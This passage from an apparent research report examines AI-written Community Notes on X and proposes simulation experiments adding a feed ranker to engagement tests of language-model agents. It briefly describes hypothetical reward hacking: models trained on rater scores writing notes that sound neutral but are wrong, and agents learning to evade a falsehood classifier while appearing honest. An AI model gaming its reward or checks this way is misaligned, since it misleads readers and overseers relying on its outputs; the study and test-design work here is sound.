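| All | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| At least 10 ratings | 18.7% | 20.9% |
| At least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| At least 50 ratings | 29.4% | 28.8% |
| Written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

The gap almost disappears in the last three rows. The comparisons by number of ratings are not entirely fair, because a note that X shows to the public may attract more ratings as a result. Matching by submission time avoids this problem but leaves only 190 AI and 215 human notes. Together, the checks make timing a convincing explanation for most of the gap.

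The AI notes had better ratings than the human notes but were not clearly more likely to be published, even when the two were written at similar times. This may be because the AI writer produced fewer bad notes but no more excellent ones, which would raise the average rating without bringing more notes over the threshold for publication. Among notes written within an hour of each other, 2.1% of AI notes and 6.0% of human notes were labelled "not helpful".

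The difference in quality may also be smaller than the average ratings suggest. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings were equal 71% of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 54.4% of the remaining comparisons.

Raters praised the AI notes' sources and neutral language but more often marked them as unnecessary. Li and Bakker found that their AI writer sometimes took jokes or opinions literally and corrected them. An engagement test that assigns the model an article can't detect this weakness, because the test always requires the model to write.

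### Choosing which posts to annotate

In R Street Institute's study of all AI writers from September 2025 to March 2026, X showed 18.0% of AI notes and only 8.9% of human notes, which appears to contradict Li and Bakker. But these notes were on different posts. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have flagged, while people can annotate anything, including posts that few raters will see. The choice of posts may therefore explain part of the AI writers' higher rate.

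*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, which uses several models to select posts and filter notes. One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a published note, based on their content, author and engagement. On the largest list of posts, it lets through only 17%. Other models then reject drafts that seem unlikely to succeed, and another deletes submitted notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three ratings.

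X also gives AI writers a strong incentive to be selective. Their daily limit depends mainly on their hit rate, which is the share of notes rated helpful minus the share rated not helpful. A writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, while one with 20% may submit 500. Doubling the hit rate can therefore raise the expected number of helpful notes minus unhelpful ones from 5 to 100 a day.

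This rewards accurate predictions about raters as well as good writing. A note usually needs at least ten ratings before X will show it, so writers have little reason to correct a false claim in a post few people see, even if the correction is clear. Miller and colleagues argue that this selectivity saves volunteers' time. In June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones, but its notes received only 22% of ratings.

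The Community Writer had also largely overcome the timing problem. Larger lists let it find posts sooner; the median post was about three hours old on the largest list and ten hours old on the smallest. When another writer proposed a note on the same post, the Community Writer's surviving note came first 60% of the time. Its published notes received 55% of all views of published notes.

### Growth in the number of notes shown

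Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, credit AI writers with supporting an 86.0% increase in the number of notes shown per day. The increase is measured from the four weeks before the first AI writer joined to the four weeks ending 20 September 2026, and it includes notes written by people. There was no comparison group, so the figure can't be used to tell how much of the growth AI writers caused.

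The researchers describe AI notes as an addition to human work. In June, 42% of posts with a published note had no note proposed by a human, but volunteers may have skipped some of those posts because they already had an AI note.

The paper's figures suggest that AI notes displaced some human ones. For every 100 notes that X showed before AI writers arrived, it showed 186 a year later. If the Community Writer still had its June share of 52%, all other writers accounted for only about 89 of these. Some of those 89 came from other AI systems, so the number of human notes shown had probably fallen by more than a tenth. R Street Institute found that the number of notes people proposed was fairly stable up to March 2026, so any decline may have come later or affected only how many of their notes were shown.

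The growth has also left a few systems writing many of the notes. Indicator reported in May 2026 that eight AI accounts were writing half of them, and that the languages and topics they covered reflected how their operators had set them up. Bridging scores can be used to reject partisan notes, but not to fill the gaps where nobody has proposed a note.

### Training writers on community ratings

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed training language models directly on the bridging score, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. The group included members of X's Community Notes team. A reward model would predict how several types of rater would respond to a draft. The system would then calculate the note intercept from these predicted ratings and use it as the reward. In the earlier example, this reward would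 favour the balanced note, although the partisan one won more approval.

Li, De and colleagues warn that a model trained on the intercept might learn to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong, which they call "helpfulness hacking". It might also settle on one bland style that offends nobody, so they suggest rewarding novelty as well as the predicted score. Large numbers of AI notes could also overwhelm the volunteers who rate them.

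The Community Writer already puts part of the idea into practice. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok that X trained further on data on which notes people found helpful. Miller and colleagues do not give the exact reward, so it may differ from the one in the proposal. X is also testing collaborative notes, in which a language model drafts a note and people's ratings guide its revision. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) examines this system on the live platform.

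There is little evidence on whether this kind of training makes notes less accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but AI writers had not yet joined. Li and Bakker's raters marked AI and human notes as incorrect at similar rates, and the AI notes cited somewhat more reliable sources, but their AI writer had no special training on ratings.

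Like the filters described earlier, a bridging score can't penalise a false detail that nobody notices. X could look for such errors by having fact-checkers examine random samples of notes from its specially trained Grok model and from the ordinary version, without telling them which model wrote each note.

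## Adding a ranker to an engagement test

A direct test would be to train the same agent several times, changing only how the platform determines who sees the agent's posts. Most of the parts already exist, for example in SiliSocS, the open-source simulator that Sarangi and colleagues used to compare feeds.

### A minimal platform

The numbers here are only a reasonable starting point.

| Part | Minimal version |
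|---|---|
| Posts | 500 posts by human writers in each round, on about 50 topics |
| Users | 1,000 personas, each with a record of 50 past reactions |
| Candidates | 50 posts drawn at random for each user |
| Slots | Ten per user |
| Predicted actions | Like, reply and share; hide, mute and report |
| Demotion rule | A classifier that catches half of false posts and cuts their scores by 80% |
| Repetition rule | X's penalty for repeated authors |
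| Reward | The likes, replies and shares that the agent's posts actually receive |

To create the histories, researchers would show each persona randomly chosen posts and record its actions. The ranker would then learn to predict each action from a user's history and a post's text, and add up the predictions as X's formula does. Researchers should hold back some of the recorded actions from training and check that the ranker predicts them better than overall popularity does, because otherwise the matching condition would not test matching.

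The agent writes a batch of posts, B, for one account. Its reward is

R = Σᵢ Σᵤ eᵢᵤ yᵢᵤ

where *i* runs over the posts in B and *u* over the users. As before, eᵢᵤ is exposure (here 1 or 0), and yᵢᵤ is the number of likes, replies and shares that user *u* gives post *i*. Training repeats these steps:

1. Write. The agent receives 20 news articles on different topics and writes one to five posts. It does this eight times, which gives eight alternative batches.

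2. Insert. The simulator puts each batch into its own copy of the platform, with the same users and rival posts, so the batches don't compete with one another.

3. Rank. The ranker scores each user's candidates, applies the demotion and repetition rules, and fills the ten slots.

4. React. The simulator decides how far each user scrolls. A language model playing that user reads those posts in shuffled order, so that a post's rank doesn't determine its place in the prompt. The user can react to any number of posts or to none, since a cap on actions can hide differences between feeds.

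5. Reward. The simulator calculates R for each batch, and training makes the agent likelier to write the batches that beat the average of the eight.

6. Update. Every 50 rounds, the ranker retrains on recent reactions, including reactions to some randomly chosen posts.

Because the agent chooses its articles and how many posts to make, it can learn to serve a niche or flood the feed, which El and Zou's agents could not do. It still can't learn to build trust and exploit it later, because each batch starts with a new account.

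### Six training conditions

The main comparison has four conditions.

| Condition | Who sees a post | Demotion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equal exposure | Random users, with the same total showings for every account | Off |
| Popularity | Users ranked by nobody's taste in particular: predictions averaged over everyone | Off |
| Matching | The users with the highest predicted response | Off |
| Matching with integrity rules | The users with the highest predicted response | On |

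Popularity and matching use the same predictions, so any difference between them comes from personalisation. Both include the negative actions and the repetition rule.

A full factorial design adds two conditions, equal exposure and popularity, both with the demotion rule on. These would show whether demotion matters more under matching, which can send a false post to people who won't report it.

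Researchers should report exposure, response and harm separately, because R combines the first two and omits the third. Exposure is the number of times each post is shown. Researchers should report response both for the users the ranker picked and for a random sample of users who see every post. The difference between the two figures is the gain from matching posts to users.

Measuring harm also takes two figures. One is the share of posts that are false, which measures what the agent learned to write, and the other is the share of showings that go to false posts, which measures what reached readers. Suppose 5 of an agent's 100 posts are false and every post is shown 100 times. Both figures are then 5%. If a demotion cuts the false posts to 20 showings each, they are still 5% of the posts but only about 1% of the showings.

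The harm check must be separate from the demotion classifier. Otherwise an agent that learned to evade the classifier would appear to have become honest. The check should also cover invented quotations and accusations, which El and Zou's probe for numbers would miss.

After training, each agent should write posts for all six conditions, including those it did not train under. If an agent trained with matching writes more false posts in all of them, then the ranker changed the agent's writing habits as well as the reach of its posts.

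Detecting small differences in harm requires many posts. Telling a 2% rate of false posts from a 4% rate takes about 1,100 posts per condition, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Telling 2% from 3% takes about 3,800. Both figures treat posts as independent, but posts from one training run are all affected by the same chance variation in training, so each condition also needs several runs.

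### The small model that X released

The code that X published on 15 May 2026 looks like an easy way to add a ranker to an engagement test. It includes a "mini" version of the ranking model with two transformer layers, four attention heads and embeddings of 256 numbers, in an archive of about 3 gigabytes. One script runs retrieval and then ranking, in the same order as the live platform. Bessi describes the update as turning an "open source dump" into a "runnable system".

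The model is useful for checking that a simulated pipeline works, but it can't substitute for the full trained model, which X has not released. As early as January, Leibniz-HBI thought the live feed probably used a specialised model instead of the published Grok model.

X's model may also be unable to score new posts by their content. Both stages use hash functions to turn an item into a position in a table, where they look up its embedding. If the functions take a post's identifier and not its text, as is common, a new post gets whatever embedding is already stored at that position. An honest post and an exaggerated one by the same account would then differ in score only by accident. Researchers would have to add and train a component that reads the text, and the result would no longer be X's model.

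A copy would also go out of date. According to heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, Elon Musk promised in January to update the code every four weeks, but the next release came almost four months later. Outsiders can't tell how much the live system changed in between.

### Validation standards

Simulations with language-model agents have a poor record on validation. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 of them and found that 15 relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the agents seemed believable. Most used a single run, and none included the sensitivity analysis that Larooij and Törnberg considered necessary. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) audited 576 studies and found that only 14 met all six of its validity criteria. *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, a position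 paper at ICML 2026, argues that the field should stop expanding and agree on shared benchmarks, open data and reproducible protocols.

The published version of the 2025 review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, sets three minimum requirements. Validation must concern the mechanism under study and use human data or pre-registered experimental benchmarks, and the results must hold across repeated runs. For a study of ranking algorithms, Larooij and Törnberg recommend checking behaviour such as sharing, or how response varies with exposure, which is much more relevant than whether the posts sound human.

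The experiment by Milli and colleagues is a suitable benchmark. It found that Twitter's ranker selected angrier tweets than those in a feed of the newest tweets. A simulated ranker trained on replies and likes should also favour angrier tweets when it ranks real ones. If it doesn't, findings about its effect on an agent's writing would be hard to trust.

*The Silicon Society Cookbook* (Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues, 2026) shows why changing one setting at a time isn't enough. The researchers ran 595 simulations with random combinations of seven settings, including the number of agents and the language model behind them. One setting let agents see their own earlier survey answers. This almost stopped the group's consensus from eroding among agents built on Qwen (the change in consensus went from −0.107 to −0.004), but made no difference among agents built on Minitaur, a model trained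 to imitate human choices.

Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues conclude that the language model matters most. It did matter most for the change in consensus, though it explained only 9% of the variation. It was practically tied with the survey setting (26.6% against 26.4%) on how easily a classifier could spot the agents' text. The recommender was not one of the seven settings, so the study can't show how much a ranker matters by comparison. The researchers also had no human baseline for opinions, and they warn against using the opinion results to call any setting more realistic.

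### Is an invented ranker worse than none?

Critics could object that an invented ranker adds more error than it removes. Platforms keep most of their ranking weights secret and often change them, as X has done since 2023. A test with an invented ranker could therefore produce a result that depends on a guessed weight, whereas a test without a ranker gives a clear answer to a narrow question.

The objection is right about forecasts, because a test with an invented ranker is unsuitable for estimating how much disinformation TikTok's ranker encourages. But equal exposure is also an invented ranker, and no large platform uses it. Researchers who want to know which features of ranking reward false posts can test many plausible rankers and claim only the results that hold across them.

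| Feature | Values to try |
|---|---|
| Action weights | Likes only, X's 2023 weights, X's August 2026 weights, random weights |
| Accuracy of matching | Low, medium, high |
| False posts caught | 10%, 50%, 90% |
| Repetition penalty | None, X's version, X's version without a floor |
| Slots per user | 5, 10, 20 |
| Ranker retrains | Never, every 50 rounds, every 10 rounds |

These values give 972 rankers, too many to test one by one, but researchers can test a random sample instead. If a result holds for all of 30 randomly chosen rankers, they can be 95% confident that it would fail for fewer than about one in ten of the 972, since 0.9³⁰ is roughly 0.04.

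*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) offers labels for the possible outcomes. Suppose the claim is that matching makes an agent write more false posts. If the claim holds with every ranker tested, it is robust within the family. If it holds only when replies have a high weight, it is "scope-limited" and has to include that condition. If the effect disappears when someone rewrites the personas as a table, the claim is "implementation-sensitive" and the effect is weak evidence about ranking. If the runs vary too much to tell, the claim is inconclusive.

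The persona example is realistic. Ye and colleagues had pairs of agents play a repeated game in which each could cooperate or defect. Changing a persona from a paragraph to a bulleted list, without changing its meaning, cut cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2. The gap between formats was about as large with Claude Haiku 4.5, but only about 1 point with DeepSeek-V3.2. Researchers should therefore vary the model that plays the users as well as the ranker. Feed length had a much smaller effect in a separate simulation of a social network, where doubling the feed from five posts to ten raised the share of interactions between like-minded agents from 54.2% to 56.8%.

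The model calls for this test would be fairly cheap. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a run with 100,000 short calls to a cheap model costs $5 at June 2025 prices, or $5,000 for 1,000 runs. They estimate half a million dollars for 1,000 runs with the larger GPT-4.1, but their figure of $100 a run gives $100,000. In the design above, only users who see the agent's posts affect its reward. If about 100 users see each batch, 1,000 rounds take 800,000 calls. With 1,000 tokens of input and 50 of output per call, that costs about $96 at the same cheap-model prices. Training under all six conditions with 30 rankers would take 180 runs and cost about $17,000, plus computing time for the agent and any repeat runs.

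A result that holds under all 30 rankers may still not hold for real people, because every ranker would serve the same simulated users. If those users rarely notice false claims, the test could produce the same wrong result with every ranker.

### Live data for calibration

Data from real platforms could narrow the family of rankers and correct the simulated users.

| What to calibrate | Data needed | Who can obtain it |
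|---|---|---|
| How far people scroll | Showings and reactions at each position | Platforms; researchers with a browser extension |
| How much matching raises response | What each user saw and did | Platforms; vetted researchers |
| How often people hide, mute or report posts | Negative actions per showing | Platforms; vetted researchers |
| How much a demotion cuts exposure | Moderation records, with showings before and after | Platforms; vetted researchers |
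| How much similar posts vary in reach | Impressions and likes on one's own posts | Any account holder |

Platforms are in the best position to add a ranker to an engagement test. Meta, Google and X's parent company all train language models and run large feeds, so they could put an agent's posts through an offline copy of the real ranker. Outsiders have fewer options. Li, Wertz and colleagues note that platforms increasingly restrict collaboration and access to their data interfaces, and that browser extensions require technical skill, money and consenting users.

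Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It lets eligible researchers collect publicly accessible data, such as posts and like counts, and lets vetted researchers request data that isn't public. The detailed rules for these requests took effect on 29 October 2025. Their examples of what researchers can request closely match what the test needs. They include individual exposure and engagement histories, data used to personalise recommendations, and results of platforms' own experiments.

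Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. The project must concern systemic risks in the EU, which can include effects on elections and public debate. An AI company therefore couldn't apply for data to tune its own model, but a university studying how ranking rewards disinformation probably could. The university would apply through a national regulator, and Ireland's regulator makes the final decision for X, Meta, TikTok and YouTube.

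Researchers may not get the data in practice, even when the law entitles them to it. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or create security risks, and a request for exact ranking weights would probably draw such an objection. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The law also doesn't give researchers control of the ranker, so even with the data they would depend on experiments that the platform had already run.

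A simulation may fit the data for the wrong reasons. *LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence*, another ICML 2026 position paper, notes that GPT-4 simulations predict many experimental results well, but that simulated respondents fail tests of stability over time and across prompts. Researchers could guard against this by fitting the simulation to one platform experiment and using it to predict another. For example, they could fit it to an experiment that changed the weight on replies, then use it to predict the effect of a change to the platform's repetition rule.
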